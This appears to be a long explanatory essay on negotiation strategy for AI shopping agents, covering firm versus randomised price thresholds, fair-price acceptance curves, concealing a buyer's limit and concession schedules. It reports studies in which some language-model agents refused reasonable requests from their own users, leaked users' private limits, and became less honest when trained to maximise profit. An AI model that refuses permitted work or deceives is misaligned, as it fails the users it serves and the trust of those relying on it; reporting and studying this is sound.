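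To the seller, this agent looks like a crowd of customers with different limits. Three quarters of the possible thresholds would lead to a sale at $700, but only one quarter would at $900. A randomised threshold therefore works as a demand curve, and the seller looks for the price that maximises his margin multiplied by the chance of acceptance. As in the earlier example with evenly spread thresholds, that price is $800, at which he sells half the time and makes $100 on average. The user gains $200 on each sale, so she also averages $100.

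If the seller knew that the buyer's threshold was fixed at $700, he would make the same $100 and she would keep $300. Randomising costs her $200 on average and doesn't raise his profit. The $200 is lost because half the time there is no sale, and each missed sale loses $400 of surplus.

### Why a firm threshold does better

The same comparison works for any randomised threshold. Let c be the seller's cost and v the user's value. Suppose the seller's best price against the random rule is p, which the agent accepts with probability a. He expects a(p − c). Now replace the random rule with a firm threshold of

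t = c + a(p − c)

The seller charges t and earns exactly what he expected before, this time for certain. The user now gains v − t, where she used to expect a(v − p). The difference is

v − c − a(p − c) − a(v − p) = (1 − a)(v − c)

When the user switches from a random threshold to a firm one, her expected gain is the chance of a missed sale times the surplus from a sale, because the firm threshold saves those sales and she gets their full surplus. She can't lose by switching, and she gains whenever the random rule would have missed some sales. She could then lower the threshold further and keep more.

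The proof assumes that the seller believes the threshold is a commitment and that the agent knows the seller's cost. If the agent doesn't know the cost, a firm threshold may be too low for a high-cost seller, and randomising it over a range might look like a sensible hedge.

*Optimal Selling Strategies* (Riley and Zeckhauser, 1983) studies the reverse problem, in which a seller faces buyers whose limits he doesn't know. It proves that a seller who can commit to any strategy, including random price cuts and rounds of haggling, can't do better than a single take-it-or-leave-it price for each buyer. Haggling lets him charge eager buyers more, but it also encourages them to refuse a high price in the hope of a lower one, and he loses more than he gains.

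The same argument applies to a buyer who commits to an acceptance rule. Under any such rule, a seller with low costs sells at least as often as one with high costs. Any such pattern of sales is an average of the patterns that firm thresholds produce, in which every seller below some cost sells and no seller above it does. The user's expected gain from a random rule is therefore at most an average of her gains from various firm thresholds, so the best of those thresholds does at least as well as the random rule.

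For example, suppose the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from $600 to $1,000. If the agent also draws its threshold at random from that range, the user gains about $33 on average. She would gain the same by not shopping half the time and otherwise announcing a firm threshold picked at random from the range. In the earlier example with these costs, the firm $800 threshold gains her $100.

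Riley and Zeckhauser found an exception when there are few buyers and the seller can call back one who refused. In their example with two buyers, this raises the seller's expected profit by about 7%. The first buyer hesitates to refuse because the second may take the item. A user with two possible sellers could use the same kind of pressure without randomising anything.

Their result also assumes that people care only about their average gain. *Possibly Final Offers* finds that a seller can profit from leaving buyers unsure whether an offer is his last, if the buyers who value the item most are risk-averse. A risk-averse seller should likewise ask less to reduce the risk of losing a sale. Suppose he judges a profit by its square root, so that $400 is only twice as good as $100. If the threshold is drawn at random from $600 to $1,000, he asks $733 instead of $800, and the user's average gain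 rises from $100 to $178. That is still less than the $300 she gains with a firm threshold of $700. A shop that sells thousands of laptops also has little reason to worry about losing one sale.

### Thresholds that only look random

Sometimes a seller should face an uncertain threshold even though nobody randomises it. For example, a company that supplies shopping agents might want to publish one acceptance rule for all its users, who value the same laptop differently.

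Basford, Condorelli and Kasyap (2026), in *Commitment via Third-Party Contracts in Bilateral Trade*, study a similar problem with the roles reversed. A buyer names the price, and the seller can commit beforehand to a rule for accepting it. If everyone knows the seller's cost, his best rule is to refuse any offer below a fixed price. If his cost is private and he must commit before he learns it, the rule should depend on his cost.

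In the laptop market, suppose the seller's cost and the user's value are each equally likely to be anything from $600 to $1,000. The best single threshold for all users is about $733, with an exception for those who value the laptop at less than that. It gains them about $30 each on average. Applying the method of Basford and colleagues to the buyer's side gives this rule instead:

threshold = $700 + (value − $600) / 4

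A user who values the laptop at $1,000 gets a threshold of $800, and one who values it at $800 gets a threshold of $750. The average gain rises to about $33. The seller's chance of acceptance falls as his price rises, but all of the uncertainty comes from real differences between users.

Users gain the extra $3 on average because the rule applies to all of them, including those who would want to opt out once they knew how much the laptop was worth to them. For example, a user who values the laptop at $620 gets a threshold of $705, so her agent may pay more than that value.

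### Refusing unfair prices some of the time

Randomising the threshold is more useful when the buyer and seller disagree about what is fair. The standard example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything.

The *Ultimatum Game* entry on Arbital, an online reference work, describes an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose the responder thinks a fair split is $5 each. If she refuses everything below $5, and a proposer offers $4.99 because he honestly thinks that is fair, both get nothing. If she accepts everything, a proposer who can predict this will offer her almost nothing. Yudkowsky suggested that she always accept $5 or more, and accept lower offers just often enough that the proposer expects slightly less than he would get by offering $5. If he proposes to keep $6, for example,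 she accepts with a probability just under five in six, so he expects a little less than $5.

For the laptop, take $700 as the fair price, which gives the seller a fair profit of $100. The agent should then accept a higher price p with a probability just below

100 / (p − 600)

This is just under one half at $800 and just under one third at $900. Arbital makes the chance "just under" by raising the fraction to the power 1.01. With that adjustment, the numbers are:

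| Price | Chance of acceptance | Seller expects | User expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | 100% | $100.00 | $300 |
| $750 | 66.4% | $99.60 | $166 |
| $800 | 49.7% | $99.31 | $99 |
| $900 | 33.0% | $98.91 | $33 |
| $1,000 | 24.7% | $98.62 | $0 |

A seller who knows the rule and his own cost asks $700, just as he would against a firm $700 threshold. The two rules differ only when he asks for more. If he wrongly believes that $750 is fair and insists on it, the sale always fails under the firm threshold but goes through two times in three under the curve. The curve therefore preserves some sales when a seller overprices by honest mistake, without rewarding sellers who do it on purpose.

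How well randomising protects the buyer depends on the shape of the acceptance curve. One reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a forum post about Yudkowsky's idea, asked why the responder shouldn't demand more by accepting with a probability equal to the square of her share. Another reader calculated that the proposer would then do best by offering her two thirds of the $10. She would accept that offer only 44% of the time, so she would average about $3. The fair-price curve does better because the seller's best price is one the agent always accepts.

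People in experiments refuse low offers more often than an agent following the curve would. The table compares the curve's acceptance rates with those Arbital quotes for a $10 game.

| Offer to the responder | People accept | Yudkowsky's curve accepts | Proposer expects from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | 100% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | 83% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | 71% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | 62% | $2.16 |
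| $1 | 20% | 55% | $1.80 |

On these figures, a proposer gains nothing by offering less than half. But Arbital also gives acceptance rates for people who scored well on a test of careful reasoning, and they accepted $4 about 92% of the time. With these people, a proposer could expect to earn more by keeping $6 ($5.52 on average) than by splitting the money evenly ($4.95).

### Who decides what is fair?

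The formula doesn't establish that $700 is the fair price. An even split of the surplus would set the price at $800, and a user who fully applied the proof about firm thresholds would choose $601.

A sophisticated seller can randomise too. Arbital suggests that a proposer facing someone who demands $9 of the $10 could agree only about half the time, so that the demand doesn't pay. Suppose a shop considers $800 fair, which would give the user a gain of $200, and meets an agent that accepts nothing above $610. The user would gain $390 at that price, so the shop agrees to it with a probability just under 200/390, or 51%. The user's average gain is then less than the $200 from accepting $800.

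In the proof, the firm threshold beats a random one because the seller takes any profit he can get. But a shop with thousands of customers can credibly refuse to meet the threshold, giving up only a $10 profit here. Its refusals then cause missed sales again. Arbital traces Yudkowsky's suggestion to a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining rule can both avoid waste and give people no reason to misstate their preferences. Yudkowsky wanted to keep that waste as small as possible.

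Other people's agents can also undermine the curve. If the seller can't tell agents apart and some are maximisers that accept anything up to $1,000, even a few can change which price is most profitable. With the numbers in the price table, one maximiser in 200 agents is enough to make $1,000 more profitable than $700, because the curve reduces the seller's expected profit from overcharging by little more than a dollar. With a steeper curve, it takes more maximisers. But once they make up more than a quarter of the agents, the seller earns more by charging $1,000 even if all the others always refuse it, so a firm $700 threshold can't bring the price down either.

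### A seller with higher costs

The curve also depends on an estimate of the seller's cost. If his cost is really $750, his expected profit at a price p is

(p − 750) × 100 / (p − 600)

The seller's expected profit keeps rising with the price, so he asks for the highest price the agent will consider. If that is $1,000, he sells about a quarter of the time and expects to make about $62. The user gains nothing even when the sale goes through. If the agent rejects everything above $900, he asks $900, and her average gain is about $33. A firm $800 threshold would have got her the laptop every time, for a gain of $200. A firm $700 threshold does no better than the curve here, because this seller can't afford to sell at $700.

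A much smaller error has the same effect. If the seller's cost is $610, he makes $90 by charging $700 but expects to make about $96 by asking $1,000.

The agent can protect itself by deliberately guessing high when it estimates the seller's cost. Suppose it builds the curve assuming a cost of $650. A seller with that cost would make $50 at the fair price of $700, so the agent accepts a higher price p with probability 50/(p − 650), which is one third at $800 and one fifth at $900. Any seller whose cost is below $650 now prefers to ask $700. As the assumed cost gets closer to $700, the curve gets steeper, until it becomes a firm $700 threshold. A designer who is less sure about costs should therefore choose a rule closer to a firm threshold, although such a rule saves fewer sales when the two sides disagree.

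Riley and Zeckhauser describe a different use for chance, which is to find out the other side's price limit. After a refusal, the agent could invite the seller to name a price and promise to accept it with a tiny probability that falls steadily as the price rises, reaching zero at $1,000. The seller does best by naming a price halfway between his cost and $1,000, so an answer of $800 reveals a cost of $600, and $875 reveals a cost of $750. The agent hardly ever has to buy at these prices, so the information costs almost nothing.

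But if a lottery costs the user almost nothing, the seller also gains almost nothing from it, so he has little reason to answer carefully. Riley and Zeckhauser call their version "predominantly a theoretical nicety". A seller who expects the agent to use his answer in the next purchase has a good reason to exaggerate his costs.

### When the buyer chooses her own value

The fair-price curve closely resembles a result in Condorelli and Szentes's *Buyer-Optimal Demand and Monopoly Pricing* (2016). In their model, a buyer chooses the probability distribution of an item's value to her, with a maximum value of 1. The seller, who has no costs, sees the distribution but not the value drawn from it, and then names one price.

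If the buyer made sure that the item was worth 1 to her, the seller would charge 1 and she would gain nothing. Instead she makes her value uncertain. In the only equilibrium outcome, the chance that her value is at least p is 1/(ep) for any price p from 1/e to 1, where e is about 2.718. Every price in that range earns the seller the same expected profit. He charges the lowest one, 1/e, and always makes the sale. Buyer and seller each expect to gain 1/e, or about 0.37.

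Scaled to a laptop that costs the seller $600 and is worth at most $1,000 to the buyer, the price is about $747. The chance that the buyer's value is at least p is 147/(p − 600), which is the fair-price curve with $747 as the fair price. The "just under" also has a counterpart here, since Condorelli and Szentes show that the buyer can make the seller strictly prefer the lowest price by moving a little probability from the highest value to the lowest.

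The buyer in *Information Design in the Hold-up Problem* (Condorelli and Szentes, 2020) and its earlier draft gets a low price by actually valuing the item less. She expects to gain about $147, and about a quarter of the $400 that she and the seller could have shared is lost, even though every sale goes through. A user faces no such trade-off if a laptop is worth $1,000 to her whatever her agent does. Her agent can act as if the laptop were sometimes worth less, get the price down to $700, and leave her with the full $300. Both papers are therefore about choices that really change what a purchase is worth, such as how much a company comes to depend on a supplier's product.

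### Noise against a seller who learns

A seller takes far longer to learn a threshold that changes at random than a fixed one, but the delay helps the user only if she pays good prices during it and afterwards.

Suppose a company's agent accepts any laptop priced at $900 or less, and the seller has discovered this threshold. The seller charges $900, and the company gains $100 on each laptop. If the agent instead picks its threshold at random between $800 and $1,000, with every value equally likely, the average is still $900, but the seller's most profitable price falls to $800. The seller is certain to make $200 at that price, whereas charging $850 would bring in $250 with only a 75% chance of a sale, for an expected profit of $187.50. The company's gain doubles to $200 a laptop, and no sales are lost.

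More noise reduces the company's gain again. When the threshold varies between $700 and $1,100, the seller asks $850 and the agent refuses more than a third of the time, so the company gains about $94 on average. A firm $800 threshold could also do everything the moderate noise did. Moderate noise helps an agent whose threshold is too high on average, provided that the seller works out the pattern.

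The fair-price curve has the opposite problem of being too hard to learn. A seller who doesn't know the rule would have to discover that $900 earns him about $1.09 less per offer than $700. Each offer at $900 earns him either $0 or $300, so he would need about 17,000 offers for the typical chance error in his average to shrink to $1.09. He might charge $900 for years, while the user averages $33 per attempt instead of $300.

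With the steeper curve that assumes a cost of $650, the seller earns $40 less by asking $900 than by asking $700, and he could notice that within a few dozen offers. A user who relies on the curve wants the seller to learn it quickly, so noise that slows his learning works against her.

### Shaping the data behind a reserve price

A buyer who returns often can also influence what the seller learns. For example, advertising platforms can use past bids to set their reserve prices. Economists call an auction prior-dependent if its rules rely on an estimate of what bidders are willing to pay. *How to manipulate truthful prior-dependent mechanisms?* (2016) concerns prior-dependent auctions that are "truthful", meaning that a bidder gains nothing by lying within a single sale.

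The weakness is easiest to see with one bidder. Suppose an advertiser bids on blocks of ads, each equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $10 to it. The platform has no costs and sets the reserve price that would have earned it the most from last month's bids. If the advertiser bids what each block is worth, the reserve is $5. The advertiser then buys half the blocks. Averaged over all blocks on offer, it gains $1.25 per block and the platform earns $2.50.

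Now the advertiser bids slightly less for blocks of middling value. For any value v between about $2.76 and $7.24, it bids

20 / (10 − v)

and it bids the full value for all other blocks. A $5 block gets a bid of $4, and no bid is more than about $1.06 below the block's value. In last month's data, every reserve from $2.76 to $7.24 now appears to earn the platform $2 per block. With slightly lower bids near the top of that range, $2.76 looks best.

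| Advertiser's bids | Reserve | Advertiser gains per block | Platform earns per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full value | $5.00 | $1.25 | $2.50 |
| Reduced in the middle | $2.76 | $2.62 | $2.00 |

The advertiser more than doubles its gain by changing its bids slightly, and it still bids high for the best blocks. Those high bids matter when rivals are also bidding, because an advertiser that bid a few cents for everything would get a low reserve but lose most of its auctions. The reduced bids have the same shape as the fair-price curve, so as the price rises, the chance of a sale falls just fast enough to cancel out the increase.

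This works only if the platform assumes the bids are truthful and gives this advertiser's bids enough weight. If the platform sets one reserve from the bids of ten thousand advertisers, a single advertiser can hardly change it, though a company whose software bids for half of them could. The advertiser must also care enough about next month to risk losing a few auctions now. If it has already told the platform its limit, its bids can no longer hide that limit.

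### Asking again

So far the laptop seller has had only one chance to name a price, but Arbital notes that real sales can involve several offers and counteroffers. If the agent draws a new threshold for each offer, the seller can keep repeating the same price. When the agent accepts $800 with probability one half, the chance that it accepts at least once in five attempts is 1 − (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 97%.

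Repetition also changes which price is best. The table treats the fair-price chances as exactly one half, one third and one quarter.

| Price | Chance that one of five offers succeeds | Seller expects | User expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | 100% | $100 | $300 |
| $800 | 97% | $194 | $194 |
| $900 | 87% | $260 | $87 |
| $1,000 | 76% | $305 | $0 |

A randomised threshold meant to keep the price at $700 encourages the seller to keep asking for $1,000. A firm $700 threshold avoids this because the agent rejects $1,000 every time.

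The agent could allow for repeated offers by lowering its chance of accepting each one. To keep its total chance of accepting $800 at one half over five offers, it would have to accept each with a probability of about 13%. But it would need to know in advance how many offers were coming, and a seller who made a single honest offer of $800 would lose the sale about 87% of the time.

Another remedy is for the agent to draw one threshold per purchase and keep it. Asking $1,000 five times is then no better than asking once. But the threshold for that laptop is now fixed, and a seller who works down from $1,000 can find it. If the agent draws the threshold from the fair-price curve, he sells at about $839 on average, and the user keeps about $161 of the $300 the rule was meant to secure. If the agent keeps the same threshold for several purchases, the seller can also use what he learned from the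 first laptop to price the rest.

The curve works as intended only if a refusal ends the talks. The agent would let each seller make one offer per laptop and, if it refused, would buy elsewhere or not at all. Riley and Zeckhauser's seller also ends negotiations after a refusal, with the buyer "shown the door". Software can follow this rule more easily than a person, but it must also recognise a seller who returns under another name or offers the same laptop bundled with a different mouse.

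### Making the seller believe the dice

In these examples, an acceptance rule lowers the price only if the seller believes the buyer will follow it. Condorelli and Szentes find that if the seller can't see the probabilities the buyer has chosen, he charges the highest possible price and the buyer gains nothing. Basford and colleagues find that a contract can't support an acceptance rule if the contract is secret or the parties can change it after hearing the price. If a user can overrule her agent after an unlucky random draw, the seller has the same reason to doubt the rule.

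A randomised threshold is harder to verify than a firm one. If an agent claims never to pay more than $700 and then pays $750, a seller who learns of that one purchase knows the claim was false. If the agent claims to accept $800 half the time, either a purchase or a refusal at that price is consistent with the claim. Only a long record could show that it accepts 60% of such offers instead.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author tried a published curve in real life. He ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, and he told his boss how likely he was to stay after each possible performance rating: 100% for the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for below average and 50% if he was put on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

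The author's boss never saw the roll, but the author had offered to send a hash, a code computed from the number behind the roll, before the decision and reveal the number afterwards. A shopping agent could do this for every offer. The hash would prove that the agent hadn't changed its number after seeing the price, but not that it had picked the number at random. If the seller also supplied a number and the two together determined the roll, neither side could control the result.

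Some readers of the post doubted that randomising added anything. One argued that a fixed threshold gives a rational opponent the same incentive, while a random one lets an optimist talk himself into making a low offer and hoping to get lucky. The first point is consistent with the proof about firm thresholds. The second describes the sales that the curve is designed to save, but it also explains why a stubborn or overconfident seller might keep asking $900.

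AI sellers may not respond to such a rule in the way the calculations assume. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six language models propose how to split amounts from $10 to $10,000 in the ultimatum game. GPT-5 mini offered the other player 7.5% on average, while Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, offered 67.9%. Applied to the $400 surplus on the laptop, these shares would mean prices of $970 and about $728.

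The models' offers also depended on whom they were playing for and against. The larger Llama model gave away most of the money when it played for itself against another AI, but far less when it advised a person. DeepSeek's model offered about 27 percentage points more when the responder was human. These differences should not matter to a seller who only multiplies his margin by the chance of acceptance.

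Araujo and Uhlig didn't give the proposers an acceptance rule, so their experiment can't show whether a language model would lower its price in response to one. A direct test would tell a seller agent the fair-price curve, let it make repeated offers in some rounds but not in others, and compare its prices with those it offers a buyer agent with a firm $700 threshold.

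## Does hiding the threshold, or letting it adapt, protect the buyer?

A seller who can't see an agent's threshold has to base his price on what he believes about buyers in general. If he thinks thresholds for the laptop are evenly spread between $600 and $1,000, he asks everyone for $800, as in the earlier examples. The table compares three users who each value the laptop at $1,000 and whose agents have firm thresholds.

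| Threshold | User keeps if the seller sees it | User keeps if it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| $950 | $50 | $200 |
| $850 | $150 | $200 |
| $700 | $300 | $0 (no sale) |

Hiding a threshold helps the user if it is above the price the seller would charge a buyer it knows nothing about. A user with a low threshold loses by hiding it because, as in Katz's work on unobserved instructions, a limit the seller can't see doesn't change the seller's price. An agent should therefore hide a high threshold and try to prove a low one.

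### Secret limits in auctions

Auction sellers face the same choice when they decide whether to publish their reserve price or keep it secret. In *Public Versus Secret Reserve Prices in eBay Auctions*, Katkar and Lucking-Reiley (2001) auctioned 50 matched pairs of Pokémon cards, half with a secret reserve and half with an equally high public minimum bid. The secret reserves made a sale less likely, kept serious bidders away and lowered the expected price.

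*Reserve Price Signaling With Public Information* (2026) suggests the opposite for cars. In its model, the seller knows more than the bidders about the car's quality, and her public reserve signals that quality. This gives her a reason to set a high reserve, even though that makes a sale less likely. Simulations based on data from a large online car auction platform suggest that a secret reserve would improve both the seller's payoff and the chance of a sale.

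The second result depends on the other side learning something about the goods from the limit. A shop learns nothing about its own laptops from a buyer's threshold, so the Pokémon result is probably the better guide. But that result may not fully apply, because those bidders could ignore a listing with a secret reserve and bid on another card, while a shop that posts a price doesn't have to decide whether a particular buyer is worth its time.

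### What AI sellers do with a buyer's limit

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether AI sellers profit from knowing a buyer's limit. Five language models haggled over groceries such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller named prices without seeing each other's. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. Each model played 80 negotiations under each set of conditions.

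The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus when she didn't know the seller's limit.

| Model | Seller doesn't know her limit | Seller knows her limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.7% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.0% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.0% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.4% | 58.3% |

With every model, buyers did better when the seller knew their limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the uninformed side making an extreme opening demand and the informed side conceding towards it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar pattern among agents that received a ranked summary of the other side's preferences. The gains were modest and often went to the side without the summary.

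These results are a poor reason to publish a limit, because a shop usually names its price first. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues had ten models take turns instead. In the shortest version, one agent made a single offer that the other could only accept or refuse. When the agents knew only that a profitable deal existed, GPT-5.1 sellers who made that offer got 68.8% of the surplus on completed deals. When both agents also knew the seller's cost and the buyer's value, those sellers got 97.3%. On a $400 surplus, the buyer's share would fall from about $125 to about $11.

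When buyers made the only offer, the same disclosure raised their share from 72.6% to 99.6%. Longer talks reduced the advantage of moving first for several models. With six messages and full information, GPT-5.1 sellers who moved first got 74.5%, but Grok 4.7 sellers still got 98.7%.

A seller who knows the buyer's limit and makes the last offer is therefore dangerous. Sellers may also start to make better use of what they know in open haggling. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained models to maximise profit, the models became better at bargaining and less honest.

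### What silence reveals

A secret threshold doesn't stay secret for long if the agent buys often, because each acceptance or refusal narrows the range of values it could have. If buyers can prove their limits, a buyer can reveal hers even if she says nothing.

Suppose 100 users want the laptop, which costs the seller $600. Eighty have a limit of $700 and 20 have a limit of $1,000, but the seller can't tell them apart. He would make a profit of $10,000 at a price of $700 and $8,000 at a price of $1,000, so he charges $700. He then offers $1 off to anyone who can prove that her limit is $700 or less. The 80 users with low limits send the proof and pay $699. The seller can now tell that the others have a limit of $1,000, so he charges them that much. His profit rises to $15,920, and those 20 users each pay $300 more although they disclosed nothing.

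Economists call this process unravelling. The seller can start it with only a small reward, because users with low limits lose nothing by revealing them. A user could prove their limit by letting the seller see the cap on a signed payment mandate.

But a user with a $1,000 limit might be able to sign a new mandate for $700. If the seller believed she couldn't replace the new mandate later, it would be a commitment of the kind Schelling described, and she would get the lower price. A seller can learn the most from silence when limits are hard to change, as with a department's annual budget or a grant for one piece of equipment.

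### Telling the model to keep quiet

Most shopping agents are language models, so the simplest way to hide a buyer's limit is to put it in the model's instructions and tell the model not to reveal it. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of agents that negotiate with one another, all the models leaked less private information when they were told which items were private, but models still leaked some.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in 1,435 negotiations over matters such as refunds, bills and second-hand sales. Each model knew the worst terms its user would accept and negotiated against a program with a fixed strategy. The table shows how often four of the models stated this limit to the other side and how often they agreed to worse terms.

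| Model | Stated the limit | Went past the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 2% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 33% | 5% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 80% | 3% |

An agent can therefore obey a limit reliably and still reveal it. Even Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best model overall, sometimes revealed its limit. In one case, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165 and added that the customer would complain to the regulator unless the credit was at least $145. The provider's program settled at $145.

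Once the program knew the limit, it always offered that amount and held to it, which made the test a worst case by design. When Liu added one disclosing sentence to a carefully written rule-based agent, the agent's average gain fell from 70% of what was achievable above the limit to zero. With two small language models, the same kind of sentence reduced the gain by about 30 percentage points in negotiations that ended in a deal with or without it. Liu ran the models with little or no reasoning and didn't test the strongest commercial ones, so newer shopping agents may leak less.

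Sellers didn't have to ask for the buyer's limit. Agents stated it only one percentage point more often, on average, when the opponent tried to extract private facts than when it cooperated. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes the same kind of failure in models trained to protect their users. The agent supports a legitimate request with a fact that nobody asked for. For example, a shopping agent might write "Could you do $850? My user can't go above $900", which sounds natural but lets the seller hold out for another $50.

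Stricter instructions can make an agent less useful. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, wrote seven ranked rules of loyalty for agents and tested 13 models with and without them. One task was to sell a used car for $15,000 without revealing that the owner would take $12,000. A model failed its user if it leaked information, gave in or refused a reasonable request. Nine models failed in at most about 20% of tests. Three failed in 54–75%, mostly because they refused things their own users wanted, and the rules didn't fix this. Li and Shi's methods reduced leaks at the expense of more refusals, or the reverse, and didn't eliminate both. When Liu gave the same rules to a Qwen model, it committed fewer breaches, but its rate of agreement fell from 59% to 26%.

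### Never giving the model the limit

A model can't reveal a threshold it was never given, so a developer can withhold it from the model, much as a card issuer can withhold a spending cap from the seller. The model might be told only to aim for $750. When the seller makes an offer, the model passes it to a short program that stores the $900 threshold and returns yes or no.

Hiding the ceiling from the model can make it negotiate worse, because a ceiling helps an agent decide when to accept, make a counteroffer or walk away, as Erdogan and colleagues point out. A model that knows only the $750 target might reject a final offer of $880, although its user would have gained $120 by accepting. The developer can prevent this by having the program check every final offer against the ceiling before the model may refuse it.

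The seller can also try to find the threshold by getting the model to query the program. If the model checks whether $950, $925 and $912 would be acceptable, he can halve the range each time, just as he could with real offers. The program should therefore respond only to signed, binding offers from the seller, and only a few times per purchase. It also shouldn't explain a refusal, because "$20 over the limit" would reveal the limit to the model, and perhaps to the seller.

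Liu gave every agent its limit, and *MAGPIE* gave every agent its full private profile. Neither test therefore measures how much withholding the limit from the agent would save, or how many good deals a less informed agent would lose.

### Offers that give the limit away

An agent that never mentions its limit can still reveal it by how it raises its offers. Programs that negotiate automatically often follow a concession schedule, which fixes how quickly the offer moves from a starting point towards the limit. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, uses a schedule of this form:

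offer in round t = start + (limit − start) × (t/T)<sup>k</sup>

Here T is the number of rounds, and k determines when the buyer concedes. She makes most of her concessions early if k is below 1 and late if k is above 1. The table shows a buyer who starts at $600 and can go up to $900 over four rounds.

| Round | Early concessions (k = ½) | Steady (k = 1) | Late concessions (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
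| 1 | $750 | $675 | $619 |
| 2 | $812 | $750 | $675 |
| 3 | $860 | $825 | $769 |
| 4 | $900 | $900 | $900 |

A seller who knows the starting point, the pace and the number of rounds can work out the buyer's limit from the first offer. With steady concessions over four rounds, a first offer of $675 is a quarter of the way from $600 to the limit, so the limit must be $900. A seller who loses nothing by waiting doesn't need this calculation, because all three schedules end at $900 and he can refuse every offer until round four. A late schedule helps the buyer only if the seller loses something by waiting or fears the buyer will leave.

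Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations in which buyers had budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. Three prediction programs learned to infer each buyer's budget from the offers and came within about $300 of it 82–83% of the time. A program that always guessed the middle of the range came that close about 10% of the time.

Adding random amounts to the offers, with the most noise in early rounds, cut this accuracy to between 33% and 40%. The share of negotiations that succeeded fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and negotiations took about 1.4 times as long. A program that adapted to the noise reached 34% accuracy, compared with 33% for the ordinary version. The simulated adversary only watched, and Rani leaves open what would happen if a seller made strategic offers to test the buyer or combined evidence from several negotiations.

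The privacy didn't save the buyers money. The final price rose from 89.0% to 90.8% of the budget, which for a $900 budget means paying about $817 instead of $801. Rani uses this share to measure success and treats the rise as a small improvement, but a buyer wants the share to be lower.

The buyer could keep a patient seller from getting the full $900 by ending the schedule at a lower price, such as $800. Like any firm threshold, this works only if the seller believes the buyer will stop there.

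### A standard that moves

While the concession schedule changes the buyer's offer within one negotiation, Simon's satisficer raises its standard for what is good enough when good offers are easy to find. For a buyer, a higher standard means a lower price threshold. If several shops offer the laptop for about $750, an agent with a $900 threshold should no longer treat $900 as good enough.

The economist Reinhard Selten's aspiration adaptation theory extends this to several goals that a person can't easily compare. In the version described in *Using Aspiration Adaptation Theory to Improve Learning* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2011), the person ranks the goals by urgency and sets a level for each. If the current levels are within reach, she raises the level of the most urgent goal she can, and if they aren't, she lowers one of them. She never calculates how much of one goal is worth giving up for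 another.

An agent buying a laptop might look for a price of $900 or less, 16 gigabytes of memory and delivery within three days. If an offer meets all three conditions, the agent might lower its price limit to $850 and look again. If no offer does, it relaxes one condition. A seller who knows that the agent relaxes price first could offer three-day delivery only at $950 and wait for the agent to raise its limit.

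Rosenfeld and Kraus used aspiration adaptation theory to predict what people do. In one task, people shopped for a television whose price averaged 1,000, with a standard deviation of 200, and each extra shop they visited cost them 15. The best rule was to buy at the first price of 789 or less, but most people's strategies fitted aspiration adaptation better than this rule. Adding information from the theory also improved predictions of how people negotiated, so sellers might be able to use it to anticipate the behavior of an agent built on the theory.

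### A learning rule for aspirations

In 2003, Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, studied a simpler rule that adjusts a single aspiration. They adapted it from work by Karandikar and colleagues on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by acting selfishly but both do better if they cooperate. After each round, the agent keeps its last action if the payoff met its aspiration and otherwise picks an action at random. It then updates the aspiration:

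new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × latest payoff

The number λ is between 0 and 1. At 0.99, the aspiration moves 1% of the way towards each new payoff.

In the paper's game, each agent repeatedly divides a fixed number of units between itself and the group. When all the agents follow the rule, they usually end up cooperating if their aspirations start high and fall slowly, because full cooperation tends to be the first outcome that satisfies everyone. If the others are always selfish, the agent loses by contributing, and its aspiration falls until it is satisfied only by contributing nothing. If its aspiration falls too fast, the agent may also become satisfied with contributing a little, and the others can then exploit it indefinitely.

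Stimpson and Goodrich prove that slow updating makes exploitation unlikely. With ten units to divide, their formula gives the agent at least about a 60% chance of learning to contribute nothing when λ, the weight it puts on its old threshold, is 0.99. The chance rises to more than 99.9% when λ is 0.999, but learning takes roughly ten times as long. They also warn that a coalition of clever agents could manipulate a satisficing agent.

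Such manipulation is easier in shopping than in the game. Payoffs in the game result from what the players actually do, but a seller who doesn't expect to make a sale that day loses nothing by quoting a high price.

### How inflated quotes hold the threshold up

Suppose a company will need a laptop in week six. In each of the first five weeks, its agent receives one quote, which expires the same day. The agent starts with a threshold of $900 and moves it a fifth of the way towards each quote, so λ is 0.8. In week six, only one shop has the laptop in stock, and that shop knows the agent's rule and all the quotes.

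In the first run, the quotes come from five independent shops. In the second, the shop that will have stock in week six sends the first three quotes, all inflated.

| Week | Market quote | Threshold afterwards | Quote with inflation | Threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $780 | $876 | $1,000 | $920 |
| 2 | $740 | $849 | $980 | $932 |
| 3 | $760 | $831 | $960 | $938 |
| 4 | $720 | $809 | $720 | $894 |
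| 5 | $750 | $797 | $750 | $865 |

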